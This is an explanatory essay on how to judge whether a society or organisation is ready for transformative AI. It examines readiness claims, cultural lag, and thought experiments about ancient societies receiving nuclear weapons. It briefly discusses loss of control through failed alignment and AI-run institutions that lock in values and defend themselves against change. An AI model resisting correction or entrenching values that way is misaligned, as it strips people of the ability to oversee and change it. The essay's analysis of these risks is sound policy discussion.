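# Judging in advance whether a society or organisation is ready for transformative AI

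## What it means to be ready for transformative AI

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence whose effects on society would be comparable to those of the industrial revolution. Experts disagree about when it will come, and some think it has begun to arrive. Readiness is a separate question from timing. A society or organisation is ready if it could absorb the technology without serious damage. People usually say simply that we are ready or, far more often, that we are not. Judging readiness in advance means working out which answer is right, and for whom, before the technology arrives.

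Miles Brundage, who led OpenAI's work on readiness for artificial general intelligence (AGI), gave one much-quoted answer. OpenAI defines AGI as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. On 23 October 2024, Brundage announced that he was leaving the company after more than six years (Fortune, 2024). In his post *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next* (2024), he wrote that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab" (a company that builds the most capable models) "is ready", and that the world was "also not ready".

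Brundage immediately added that he did not think OpenAI's leadership would find the statement controversial, and that whether the company and the world were "on track to be ready at the relevant time" was a different question. An organisation that is not ready now may still be ready when it needs to be. According to Obsolete's *End of an Era*, Brundage used "ready for AGI" to mean roughly being ready to develop, deploy and govern ever more capable AI safely, securely and beneficially. OpenAI disbanded his team when he left and moved its members to other teams. The statement is an informed insider's judgement, but the public cannot check it in detail, because Brundage told the executives and the board where OpenAI's gaps lay and gave the public only the broadest reasons.

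His later posts are gloomier. In *Time's Up for AI Policy*, from December 2024, he judged that AI developers would not run out of ideas, chips or energy, and that society was much more likely to "run out of time to prepare". He wanted comprehensive regulation in the United States by the end of 2025, along with far more AI expertise in government, better safety practices at the companies and progress in talks on military AI. By February 2026, in *We're in Triage Mode for AI Policy*, he thought the best outcome still possible was to "just barely avoid some of the worst case scenarios". He had by then founded AVERI, a nonprofit institute that presses for independent safety audits of AI companies (Kahn, 2026, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute*). This gives him a stake in whether society is judged ready, though his views might well have led him to found the institute.

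The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also worries that society isn't ready for what is coming, according to CBS News in *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says* (2026). The campaign group ControlAI titled a 2026 piece *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI*. By contrast, the Knight First Amendment Institute's essay *AI as Normal Technology* places AI in the same class as electricity and the internet, as a tool that people can and should keep under control without drastic policy interventions. Much of this disagreement is about what is coming and how fast, though the word "ready" obscures that.

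### Five things a claim of readiness must name

Readiness is the ability of a named recipient to receive a named capability, at a given pace, without harm beyond a stated limit. The recipient is the society, state or organisation that gets the capability, whether by gift, purchase, diffusion or its own invention. A usable claim of readiness also specifies a fallback, which is what the recipient will do if harm exceeds the limit. The fallback determines how much harm results from a mistaken judgement of readiness, though it does not make the recipient any more ready.

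Brundage's statement specifies the recipients (the labs and the world) and, through OpenAI's definition, a capability. It gives the pace only as "the relevant time" and includes no limit or fallback. These omissions are a minor fault in a farewell post, but they mean that nobody could later show that the statement was right or wrong.

A narrower case is a national health service facing AI that helps people design pathogens. The capability reaches the country by diffusion once anyone, at home or abroad, can use it to start an outbreak, whether or not the health service owns or wants such a system. Naming the health service as the recipient leaves out the police, the border authorities and the firms that make DNA to order, so the country's readiness can differ from the health service's. A country whose DNA suppliers screen every order might be fairly safe even with a mediocre health service,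 while one without such screening depends much more on its hospitals.

Readiness also depends on which AI capability is in question. Existing vaccine stocks may provide much of the protection needed if a model helps an amateur reproduce a known disease, but they may be useless if it helps an expert alter a virus to evade existing immunity. An assessor therefore cannot judge readiness by counting vaccine doses without asking which capability they are meant for. *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (Nielsen, 2024) argues more generally that whether a technology is ruinous depends on its surroundings. For example, a pathogen that would devastate one population does little harm to another that is immune to it. The essay also describes how researchers accidentally made mousepox, a disease of mice, far deadlier, and how later work achieved much the same even against vaccinated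 mice.

Readiness also depends on the pace of change. Regulators approved the first Covid-19 vaccines about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome. That is remarkably fast if a new pathogen appears every few decades, but it might be hopelessly slow if several appear in a year. Some forecasters expect AI to compress a century of technical change into a decade. The pace of preparation matters too, and readiness can fall even when the technology doesn't change. Brundage complained in 2026 that governments had gutted public health programmes during the previous year, had not promised in advance to buy large quantities of vaccine, and had not paid to make far-UVC (ultraviolet lighting that kills germs in the air) cheaper.

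The part of a readiness claim that people most often leave out is how much harm would count as failure. *Sam Altman Says the World Is Going to Have to Suffer* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the world should accept "some bad things happening" for the sake of AI's benefits. He ruled out catastrophic risk and loss of control, according to *Sam Altman says the world should accept ‘some bad things’* (Sunil, 2026). Many harms fall between "some bad things" and catastrophe. Brundage counts a biological weapon that kills billions among the worst cases. He puts attacks that kill thousands or millions one step below, among the harms he thinks the world will probably not avoid entirely. A decent health service might count as ready if failure meant billions of deaths, but perhaps none would if it meant a few thousand.

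As a fallback, the health service could cancel routine surgery, open emergency wards and ask its neighbours for staff and ventilators, though asking neighbours fails if the same epidemic has reached them. A company can cut off access to a model it runs on its own computers, but nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have already downloaded. Two countries with identical hospitals may therefore face very different risks from the same misjudgement.

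With all five parts filled in, the claim might be that the health service of a country of 60 million people can hold deaths from a single outbreak below 10,000. In this example, the service faces models that let a trained biologist modify a known respiratory virus, and it expects anyone to be able to download such models within a year of their first appearance. If deaths pass 10,000, the government will close schools and workplaces and release a reserve of protective equipment that it already holds. The figures are invented, and a minister might prefer others, but an inspector could check how many days the laboratories need to identify a new virus and whether the reserve exists.

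Shorter tests leave some of this out. Keep The Future Human's *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?* proposes three questions about any risk: whether very capable AI would allow the harm at a new scale, whether anybody would gain from causing it, and whether existing institutions would effectively prevent it. If the answers are yes, yes and no, there is likely to be trouble. The test is a quick way to identify worrying risks, but it only considers whether institutions can prevent harm, and some institutions mainly limit it. A health service, for example, seldom prevents an outbreak but is responsible for keeping it small.

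Before he left OpenAI, Brundage had tried to break the question into parts. In *Scoring Humanity's Progress on AI Governance* (2023) he graded the world on several ingredients of success. Shared understanding of the problem got a B-, regulation a C+, technical tools for safety a C-, and "societal resilience" an F, mostly because of deepfakes, scams and the coming politics of job loss. Brundage assumed AGI within the decade and forecast how each effort would look in retrospect if current trends continued, so the grades measure whether the world was on track, not whether it was ready in 2023. He admitted that he had no airtight argument that the ingredients would be enough together. He also graded humanity as a whole, so a health minister could learn little from the list about hospitals.

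### Adopting AI and receiving it safely

Much published work on "AI readiness" is about whether a firm or a country can use AI profitably, not whether it is ready for transformative AI. *Ready for What?* (Wang, Adel and colleagues, 2026) reviews the frameworks for organisations, which cover strategy, data, skills, technical resources, culture and managers' commitment. These are sensible things for a company to check before it buys software, but a company could do well on all of them and still have no idea what it would do if the software failed or an attacker took it over.

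Readiness to adopt AI can rise while readiness to receive it safely falls. If a health service hands its bookings, laboratory reports and emergency triage to AI systems, its adoption score rises and patients may well benefit. But if it also lets the old procedures lapse, a single outage will stop more of the hospital than before. Adoption can also improve safety, since a service that uses AI to read genetic data from patient samples may notice a strange virus sooner. A high adoption score is therefore weak evidence for or against readiness to receive AI safely. Disaster researchers instead measure a country's vulnerability to shocks and its capacity to cope and adapt.

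Wang and colleagues also found evidence that readiness depends on the task. They recruited 982 people online to rate up to 17 challenges each in medicine, manufacturing, hospitality, cyber security and ethics, which gave 15,200 ratings. Participants rated how complex each challenge was and how well prepared the community was for it, both on a scale from 1 to 5. When a participant rated a challenge one point more complex than their own usual level, they rated readiness about 0.21 points lower. People who found everything complex did not give systematically lower readiness scores. Stable differences between participants accounted for 32.5% of the variation in readiness scores. The rest was variation among individual answers, including differences in how each person viewed different challenges.

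The survey collected opinions about preparedness, and the largest professional group in the sample, 29%, described its background as non-technical. The survey also did not define "community" precisely, so participants may have had different groups in mind. The results cannot show that any hospital or factory is ready. They do give reason to distrust averages, because the same observer sees the same society as prepared for some things and unprepared for others, and a single score hides the difference.

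### Cultural lag and the Collingridge dilemma

People worried about societies falling behind their tools long before AI. In *Social Change* (1922), the American sociologist William Ogburn named this problem cultural lag. He divided culture into material things, such as machines and buildings, and the "adaptive" customs, laws and institutions through which people live with those things. The two parts depend on each other, so when the machines change first, people suffer from the mismatch until the laws change too. His main example was the industrial accident. By the late nineteenth century, factory machinery was injuring large numbers of American workers, who were mostly not the people writing the laws. The courts went on applying rules of employers' liability from the age of small workshops, and the states began to pass lasting workers' compensation laws only around 1910.

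*The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, makes a version of the same complaint under the name "pacing problem", meaning that AI advances in months and policy in years. This lag makes readiness difficult to judge in advance because the assessor has to judge institutions that do not exist yet. The laws in force when the capability arrives will differ from today's, and nobody can be sure how far behind the capability they will be.

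David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a different problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can still change its course cheaply, but they cannot foresee its effects well enough to know what to change. By the time the effects are clear, factories, habits and jobs have grown up around the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge gave the example of a British royal commission of the 1900s that studied the motor car and considered the dust thrown up from untarred roads the most serious problem. The mathematician John von Neumann made a similar observation in a 1955 essay, which Nielsen quotes at length. He wrote that the transformations technology brings are not predictable in advance and that most "first guesses" about them are wrong. ITU notes that even AI developers face immense uncertainty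 about the technology's future risks and uses.

Even if Collingridge was right, assessing readiness for something really new can still be worthwhile. Lag is the difference between how fast a technology spreads and how fast a society responds, and an assessor can estimate both, at least roughly. If a country needs three years to build a vaccine plant and the dangerous capability will be everywhere in one, an assessor can judge the country unready without foreseeing the details of the outbreak.

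Some possible effects of transformative AI are also better understood than others. People have known for decades what a man-made epidemic would do, though not when one might happen, how bad it would be or who would cause it. Anyone predicting how constant company from machines will affect friendship or politics is much closer to the royal commission's position with the car. An assessor can reasonably give a firm verdict on readiness for an epidemic and decline to give one on readiness for changes to friendship.

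Showing that a recipient is ready also takes more evidence than showing that it is unready. The lack of one necessary piece, such as a laboratory network, is enough to show that it is unready for a given harm, so that finding can be quite solid. To show that it is ready, an assessor must check every piece and may still have overlooked a danger, so that finding stays provisional. A determined critic can always find something missing, which is one more reason to insist on a stated limit of harm. Collingridge's own remedy was to prefer decisions that people can reverse quickly and cheaply once they discover a mistake, and the fallback in a claim of readiness serves that purpose.

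### Why the question is pressing in late 2026

In September 2026 Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, said that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, spoke of "the AGI era". The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man gave a definition or a test. The claim that the technology is here can therefore be as incomplete as the claim that the world is not ready for it. On 23 November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that superintelligence "is arriving" and that what people do over the next year could matter greatly, according to IANS's *'Handover of society' to AI is risky as superintelligence is arriving* (2026). Wang pointed to news of an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem mathematicians had worked on for some 150 years, as the "beginning of a significant change". The heads of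 several AI companies have called for a slower pace.

Preparation has lagged behind discussion. Brundage's deadline for comprehensive American regulation passed at the end of 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Lehane (2026), wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that no company, industry or government could meet the challenge alone. Lehane also asked for mandatory national safety rules and promised to support state laws "until Congress acts".

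## The thought experiments: giving early societies modern weapons

People who think the world is not ready for AI often support this view with a story in which an ancient society gets modern weapons and destroys itself. The story is easy to agree with, partly because the teller rarely explains how the weapons arrive, who controls them or why anybody uses them. The published versions are more specific and differ considerably. Together they cover four factors: how easily people can get destructive power, how careful the people who have it are, how fast it arrives, and whether anybody can undo a mistake. A society might do well on one of these and badly on another.

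### How easily destruction is available

*Three Worlds Collide* (2009), a science fiction novella by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the dangers of AI, includes a thought experiment about the ancient Greeks. A human spaceship meets two alien species, one far more advanced than humanity and intent on remaking it. The ship's Confessor watches over the crew's sanity. In the fifth part, he asks the commander whether history would have looked different if the laws of physics had let the Greeks make the equivalent of nuclear weapons from materials lying around, so that destroying a country was no harder than mixing gunpowder. The commander answers that history "would have been shorter".

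The Confessor does not suggest that the Greeks were less wise than anyone else. He remarks that humanity is lucky to live under physical laws that rule out cheap, irresistible weapons, then asks how anyone could be sure of that, since a physicist who found such a weapon would hide it. In the novella, physicists seem to have hidden one. The ship's engineer has just learned that a physical constant is ten billion times larger than its textbook value, which means that any ship with a medium-sized drive can blow up a star. The crew are sane and well-meaning, but within minutes most of them favour doing so, because the explosion would cut the aliens off from the rest of humanity, even though it would also kill the crew.

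Yudkowsky wrote the novella to illustrate points about metaethics and rational conduct, so it would be unfair to judge a few lines of its dialogue as a policy argument. Anyone who uses its example of the Greeks to argue about policy has to explain why modern weapons would have cut history short.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) describes a scenario called "easy nukes", which starts from a real event. On 12 September 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard read in a newspaper that Lord Rutherford had dismissed the idea of useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". Annoyed, Szilard went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Later work showed that a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very hard to produce. Bostrom asks the reader to suppose that a bomb had needed only a battery, some metal and some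 glass.

In this scenario Szilard wants to keep his discovery secret. Few of his colleagues will stop publishing unless he tells them why, and telling them would spread the secret. With Albert Einstein's help he convinces President Roosevelt's government of the danger, as he did in reality. The real government responded by building the bomb. Bostrom considers what else the government could have done if everybody else could build one too.

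The government could ban nuclear physics outside secure government laboratories. The ban would face enormous legal and political opposition, especially because the government could not explain its reasons in public. If it passed anyway, universities would close their physics departments, and the expelled students would try to guess the secret. Some would guess right and tell their friends. Laboratory staff would accidentally reveal information, spies would take the secret abroad, and foreign scientists would discover it independently.

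The government could also try to remove the ingredients. A civilisation needs metal, but the police could confiscate glass and batteries. Bostrom thinks the political will for this would probably come only after bombs had gone off in a few cities. Even then, people would hide batteries, and pieces of glass would lie about for a long time. In what he calls the optimistic scenario, attackers destroy many cities and the survivors live without electricity or glass, under a state that uses informers, police raids and execution on the spot. In the pessimistic one, order collapses and factions fight nuclear civil wars until nobody can build a bomb. The knowledge of how to build one survives, however, so the danger returns once people relearn how to make sheet glass and generators.

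Both outcomes depend mainly on the number of people who can build a bomb. Bostrom assumes that any randomly chosen person has some small chance of wanting to destroy a city, whether from hatred, delusion, greed or curiosity. If N people can destroy a city, and each independently does so with probability p in a given year, the chance of at least one attack that year is 1 − (1 − p)^N, which approaches certainty as N grows. Suppose, for illustration only, that p is one in a million. If nine people have the means, the same as the number of states with nuclear weapons, the chance of an attack is about one in 111,000 a year. If 100 million people do, an attack is practically certain, and the expected number is 100 a year.

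The comparison shows that a people's character can do little to offset a large increase in the number of people who hold nuclear weapons. For 100 million holders to be as safe as nine, each would have to be about 11 million times less likely to attack, and it is hard to imagine any schooling or moral progress that would achieve this. The comparison doesn't measure the actual risk of nuclear war, because states are not randomly chosen individuals.

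Bostrom also varies how hard the weapon is to make. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one bulky device of a few kilotons, most cities would probably survive and the invention might not threaten civilisation, but it would if the same team could spend the year making a germ that killed billions. He counts as devastation anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global output that lasts over a decade. Most versions of the thought experiment about ancient societies give no such threshold.

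The hypothesis in Bostrom's title is that continued technological progress will at some point make such devastation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". By this he means that states cannot reliably stop small groups from acting, that no authority can reliably settle the gravest disputes between states, and that people's motives vary widely. A society ready for easy nukes would therefore need extremely effective policing, which Bostrom stresses a state could not build overnight. In a bad case, someone might use the discovery within hours or days.

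Bostrom regards it as an open question whether the vulnerable world hypothesis is true, though he thinks it unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. He also offers no overall judgement on whether more surveillance and stronger global government would be good. In a reply on the blog Overcoming Bias, also titled *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Robin Hanson accepts Bostrom's search for unnoticed benefits of stronger government but asks that people look equally hard for unnoticed harms.

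Whether humanity was lucky in 1933 depends on how close physics came to allowing a cheap bomb. Nielsen (2023) observes in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* that the energy in a nuclear explosion is cheap. The Manhattan Project cost more than $20 billion in 2023 dollars, but if somebody could efficiently turn electricity into a nuclear explosion, the power would cost around $50,000 per kiloton. Cities are protected because plutonium and enriched uranium are hard to make, and nobody could have known this before doing the physics.

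Nielsen thinks people underrate deliberate search when they argue that somebody would have stumbled on an easy superweapon by now if one were possible. Random events would produce the enormous number of possible arrangements of matter very slowly, while a person who understands the science can go straight to the dangerous ones. He imagines a planet with an atmosphere of carbon dioxide and sands of magnesium grains, each with a thin protective coating. Fire is almost unknown there, so the inhabitants have every reason to feel safe. But once they understand enough chemistry, any of them can make a little oxygen and a strong spark and set the whole landscape alight.

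Nielsen's Friendly World Hypothesis, roughly the opposite of Bostrom's view, is that humanity is extremely unlikely ever to reach capabilities that make its own end nearly inevitable, even with today's weak policing and governance. The Greek story gives no reason to prefer either hypothesis, because its teller assumes a vulnerable world.

### How careful the holder is

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) compares humans facing an intelligence explosion (a very rapid rise in machine intelligence) to "small children playing with a bomb", a line quoted in The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday*. The longer extract on the quotation site Quotewise identifies the problem as a mismatch between the power of the plaything and "the immaturity of our conduct". It adds that people are "not ready now" for superintelligence and will not be for a long time.

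The child's situation differs from that of a Greek who knows an easy recipe, because the outcome depends on the holder's judgement. A sensible adult who found the same bomb would leave it alone. Bostrom, quoted in Calum Chace's *book review superintelligence*, advises putting the bomb down gently and backing out of the room. But he adds that there are many children, each with a separate trigger, and no adult in sight. The number of holders then matters again, because one reckless child is enough to set off an explosion.

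The image expresses a conclusion that Bostrom defends in the rest of the book, but it isn't evidence that humanity resembles the child. A reader who finds the comparison fitting has probably already accepted much of that conclusion.

Caution also offers only limited protection. In a scenario Bostrom calls "safe first strike", only powerful states can build nuclear weapons, but a state that attacks first can destroy all of its rival's weapons and escape retaliation. This could arise if submarines were easy to track and missile launches were hard to detect. Two prudent governments might then go to war because each fears that the other will strike first. In the real Cold War, both sides had a reasonably secure ability to retaliate by the mid-1960s, and strategists widely believed that this made a first strike less tempting.

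Careful people also make mistakes. Before the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, American scientists calculated a yield of 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8. The explosion reached 15 megatons because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would not contribute. During the Manhattan Project, scientists had also calculated whether a nuclear explosion could set fire to the atmosphere, and concluded correctly that it could not. Bostrom considers it lucky that the mistake was in the Castle Bravo calculation rather than the earlier one. An ancient society could not have attempted either calculation. "Immaturity" in these thought experiments can thus mean a lack of self-restraint, a lack of institutions or ignorance of physics, and a society with plenty of self-restraint might still blow itself up.

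### How fast the power arrives

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, ask what would happen if AI that does research compressed the last century's technological change into a decade. Their thought experiment doesn't involve an early society. Their abstract allows for a century of progress in a few years. Each new technology would bring important decisions that are hard to reverse, and people would have far less time to make each one.

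The history of nuclear weapons gives some idea of what a tenfold speedup in technology would be like. Chemists in Berlin discovered fission in December 1938, and the first bomb test followed in July 1945. At ten times the pace, that interval would have been about eight months, and the Soviet Union would have tested its own bomb about five months later. The treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons opened for signature in 1968, 23 years after the first test. If diplomats still needed 23 years, technology would advance during that time by as much as it would have in 230 years at the old rate.

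The people in this scenario have the same judgement and much the same institutions as the people who got through the real century, and the weapons need not be any easier to build. The only difference is that they have less time. The scenario assumes that institutions speed up much less than technology, which may be wrong. MacAskill and Moorhouse themselves list better collective decision-making among the things AI could bring.

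MacAskill and Moorhouse also argue that people should start preparing now, because some problems will arrive, and some opportunities will close, before AI can help with them. They count among these problems new weapons, a seizure of power by whoever controls the AI, and the question of what rights digital minds should have. They therefore disagree with people who think everything depends on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. Those people think humanity will either fail at alignment and lose control for good, or succeed and let AI solve its other problems.

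### Whether mistakes can be undone

In another kind of story, an earlier society builds a powerful AI and gives it that society's own values, which could go badly even if nobody died. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) notes how much moral opinion has changed in a few thousand years and asks "What if we too look like barbarians" to people a little later. Programmers who gave an AI a short list of moral principles might make their own errors permanent. He also imagines Americans of 1800 seeing the America of 2000. Many would be horrified, and even most abolitionists would recoil from marriages between black and white people. With a veto over the future, they would have blocked changes that most people now regard as progress.

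Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an article in an online encyclopaedia of AI alignment, uses the example of ancient Greeks who invent superintelligence and program in their own values directly. According to the article, they would have chosen glorious death in combat. The article's question is what they could have done that would not "irretrievably warp the future" from a later point of view. The description of Greek values is a caricature, but the example requires only one value that later people would reject.

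Yudkowsky answers that the AI should do what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be, at least where those wishes agree. He tests the idea by imagining al-Qaeda programmers who are about to build a superintelligence and sincerely fear getting it wrong. They might ask what advice they would give an American atheist in the same position, and then follow it themselves. Telling the atheist to obey the Qur'an would be useless because he would refuse, so they would have to find advice that could rescue anyone from deep errors, including errors they did not know they were making.

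Arbital's article points out that if the Greeks inspected what their AI was going to do, they might be appalled by the absence of glorious deaths and change it back. If they refused to look, they might miss a technical fault that destroyed them. A society that mistrusts its own values still needs to check that its AI works, but it may reimpose those values when it does.

All of this matters more if an AI could preserve a society's values for much longer than laws and customs have, as Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* (2023). They call a feature of the long-term future locked in when it goes from being quite uncertain to having far fewer likely outcomes. An institution run by AI systems could store detailed values digitally, correct copying errors and keep copies in many places. In hard cases, it could consult a fresh copy of an AI with the original values. They think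 such an institution could last for millions of years if the great majority of powerful states backed it and gave it the means to defend itself.

The three writers argue about what is feasible, not what is likely. Their case requires a solution to the alignment problem, which nobody yet has, and they acknowledge that very few people might want an institution they could not later change. They also note that stability could protect good things, such as liberal democracy. Even so, the real Greeks could not have created an unchangeable institution, because their children could disagree with them and their conquerors did.

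### From the ancients to AI in numbered steps

When people use a story about an ancient society with modern weapons to argue for a policy on AI, their argument usually has seven premises and a conclusion. The story supplies only the first premise, and the person making the argument assumes the other six.

1. An ancient society with easy access to weapons of nuclear power would have destroyed itself. (Supplied)
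2. It would have done so because its people and institutions were too immature for such power. (Assumed)
3. Any recipient that is too immature for a power will probably suffer a catastrophe if it gets that power. (Assumed)
4. Transformative AI will bring power on a comparable scale. (Assumed)
5. Our society is too immature for AI, much as the ancients were for the weapons. (Assumed)
6. We can delay AI, and we would become readier during the delay. (Assumed)
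7. The delay would cost less than the harm it prevented. (Assumed)
8. Therefore we should not receive AI yet. (Conclusion)

Premise 1 is fairly safe if the weapons are easy to make and nobody has a defence against them, because the chance that someone uses them grows with the number of people who hold them. Premise 2 is much weaker. "Easy nukes" is set in the twentieth century and involves Einstein and the United States government, yet the outcome is about as bad as it is for the Greeks. Changing the people therefore makes little difference while the weapon remains easy to make. If the weapon is hard to build, the people of the 1930s produce actual history, in which nobody has exploded a nuclear weapon in war since Nagasaki. The Greek and "easy nukes" cases thus show how much depends on whether physics happens to make the weapon easy to build, and rather little about the immaturity of a people.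 Actual history does not prove that modern people are mature, either, as Bostrom notes that some scholars think the world needed a good deal of luck to survive the Cold War.

A better test of premise 2 would be a story in which the rulers of Athens and Sparta receive a few finished warheads and cannot make more. With so few holders, the result depends on what those rulers want, what they understand and who can restrain them. Many people probably imagine something like this when they talk about giving weapons to the ancients, though neither Yudkowsky nor Bostrom tells it that way. This version also makes premise 1 less obvious, because a handful of warheads might ruin both cities and leave most of Greece standing. Real cases in which less prepared societies received powerful weapons are better evidence of what such rulers do than thought experiments are.

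Arbital's example of the ancient Greeks gives premise 2 its best support. If the Greeks fix their own values in an AI, the future goes wrong because of what they believed, and a wiser people would have produced a better one. But the example is a problem for premise 6. If every generation seems barbaric to a later one, no amount of waiting will produce people who can safely make their values permanent. Yudkowsky therefore proposed a design that could correct its makers' errors, rather than asking people to wait until they were wise.

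The other scenarios do not directly support the conclusion either. Bostrom considers a general halt to technology exceedingly unpromising, though he favours slowing particular dangerous technologies while speeding up protective ones. In the easy nukes scenario, a delay would help only if people used it to build policing or defences. MacAskill and Moorhouse's scenario gives the most direct reason to slow down, because its problem is a shortage of time, but they call for preparation. The image of the child comes closest to an argument for waiting, but it assumes premise 5.

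None of the weapons stories is relevant to premise 7, because the Greeks would lose nothing by waiting for a bomb, while people who wait for AI may go without new medicines.

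## Testing whether such an intuition can guide policy

The feeling that ancient Greeks with nuclear weapons would have destroyed themselves is an intuition, a judgement that arrives before any worked-out reason for it. Intuitions are often right, and people could hardly think about unprecedented events without them. But before a government delays or hurries a technology because of one, it can check whether the conclusion follows even within the story, and whether the story and the real case are alike enough in the ways that matter for the conclusion to carry over. It can also check whether something irrelevant could have produced the feeling, and whether the judgement still holds if the date is changed.

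### Inside the story and outside it

Scientists judge an experiment's internal and external validity separately. Internal validity is the degree to which the result was caused by what the experimenters did. External validity is the degree to which a conclusion reached in an imagined or controlled case holds in the real one. A trial of a blood-pressure drug in healthy 30-year-old men may show conclusively that the drug worked in those men, but still be a poor guide to treating an 80-year-old woman with kidney disease.

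James Wilson, a philosopher at University College London, applied the distinction to philosophers' imagined cases in *Internal and External Validity in Thought Experiments* (2016). To test whether a factor matters, a philosopher removes everything else from the case. This can make the case easier to judge, but it also makes the judgement harder to apply to ordinary life, where the missing details may change what the factor does.

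The Oxford philosopher Kathleen Wilkes argued that many imagined cases fail even before anyone applies their conclusions elsewhere, because they don't give the reader a settled case to judge. In *Real People* (1988) she discussed stories in which people split in two like amoebae, which philosophers use to ask what makes somebody the same person over time. Wilkes objected that these stories leave the background conditions unspecified. The reader needs to know how often people split, whether they can predict or prevent it, and what marriage or a university would be like in a society whose members kept doubling.

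The story about the Greeks leaves at least as much open. The ending could depend on how an Athenian in 430 BC would get a bomb to Sparta, whether the survivors could tell who sent it, and whether anyone has seen one explode before the war begins. If the bomb has to travel by ox cart and everyone has watched a test on an empty island, the Spartans might search the carts and the Athenians might fear retaliation. If a traveller can carry it in a bag and nobody can trace the sender, that fear would restrain hardly anyone. A reader who feels sure of the ending has probably filled in these details without noticing, and two readers who agree may have filled them in differently.

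A thought experiment can leave out details that wouldn't change its answer. Galileo argued against the idea that heavier things fall faster by imagining a heavy ball tied to a light one. If the idea were true, the light ball would slow the heavy one, but the pair would also fall faster than either ball alone because it weighs more. The colour of the balls makes no difference. Wilkes's complaint applies only where the missing details would change the answer, and we can test this by filling them in several ways to see whether the answer changes. For the Greeks it changes a good deal, unless the bombs are cheap, hard to trace and available to nearly everybody.

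Rachel Cooper's *Thought Experiments* suggests also checking whether the imagined scenario is consistent. On her account, a person who asks "what if" changes their picture of the world to fit the question, then works through everything else that would change. The scenario is possible if they end with a consistent picture and impossible if they cannot build one. Yudkowsky's version of the Greek story changes the laws of physics, and few readers follow through all the consequences. If common materials could produce a nuclear explosion as easily as gunpowder, potters and smiths might well have set some off by accident long before anyone built the Parthenon. The Greeks of that world would either not exist or have lived with the danger for generations and formed customs about it. The story avoids this problem if people would hardly ever find the recipe by chance. But even a consistent version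 shows only that the disaster could happen, and policymakers also need some idea of how likely it is.

The story also has to support its conclusion for the right reason. Easily made bombs would ruin almost any society, so only the version with a few warheads and a few rash rulers can show the danger of immaturity. Even if their rashness clearly causes the ruin, the external question remains of whether rashness has the same effect today. A rash king with no adviser who understands fallout is in a different position from a rash president among generals, judges and journalists, some of whom may delay his decisions. Modern rashness could also be worse, since orders now travel faster. Settling this requires evidence about real recipients rather than more imagining.

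### Where the certainty comes from

An intuition can feel the same whether it comes from a deep likeness between two cases or a superficial one. Thomas Gilovich's *Seeing the past in the present* (1981) reported three experiments on this. In the third, 42 political science students read about an invented crisis in which a small country faced an aggressive neighbour, and recommended what the United States should do. Gilovich varied details that had no bearing on the right answer. In one version, refugees fled in boxcars and officials met in Winston Churchill Hall, which recalled the Second World War. In another, the refugees fled in small boats and the hall was named after Dean Rusk, the American secretary of state for most of the Vietnam War. Students who read the Second World War cues tended to recommend a more forceful response.

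The other two experiments tested the same idea on experts in a different field. Fourteen sportswriters and 18 college football coaches rated imaginary players, giving higher ratings when the description included an irrelevant comparison with a professional who played in the same position. Their experience did not protect them, at least in that task. These groups are very small by current standards, and effects found in groups of that size often shrink when researchers repeat the experiment with more people.

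Later work on analogies suggests that the effect is real but often slight. Ghilani, Luminet and Klein (2022), in *When History Seems to Repeat Itself*, ran four studies on events that were still unfolding. In the first two, 132 students, mostly Belgian, and then 392 British adults read a lesson that blamed the Second World War on either the harsh Treaty of Versailles of 1919 or the soft Munich Agreement of 1938. They then read that the United States had been either tough or conciliatory in its nuclear talks with Iran, and estimated how Iran would behave over the next five years. If the lessons carried over, people who had read about Munich should have expected worse results from a conciliatory policy, and those who had read about Versailles should have expected worse results from a tough one.

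Neither study found this among the participants as a whole. It appeared mainly among those who reported knowing little about Iran and the news. Pooling all four studies, Ghilani and colleagues put the average effect at 0.08 standard deviations (a measure of how widely individual answers spread), well below the 0.2 that psychologists usually call small. For people whose knowledge was one standard deviation below the average, the effect was 0.24. That might be the more relevant figure for transformative AI, because nobody knows much about a technology whose main effects lie ahead. This is a guess, because the studies measured how well people followed current events, and being unfamiliar with the news is different from not knowing what a future technology will do.

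Analogies can also win approval for a decision. *Learning From Yesterday, Today* (Blair, Lendway and Schwartz, 2024) reports three experiments in which 4,444 Americans were given descriptions of foreign policy decisions, with the president's justification varied. When the president used a historical analogy, the share who thought he had chosen the best strategy was on average 7.4 percentage points higher than when he used none. Analogies were more persuasive than appeals to gut feeling, but no more persuasive than other reasoned justifications, such as experts' advice. So finding the Greek story convincing is a fairly ordinary response to being given a reason. Blair and colleagues also warn that a leader who draws the wrong lesson from history could use an analogy to win support for an unwise policy.

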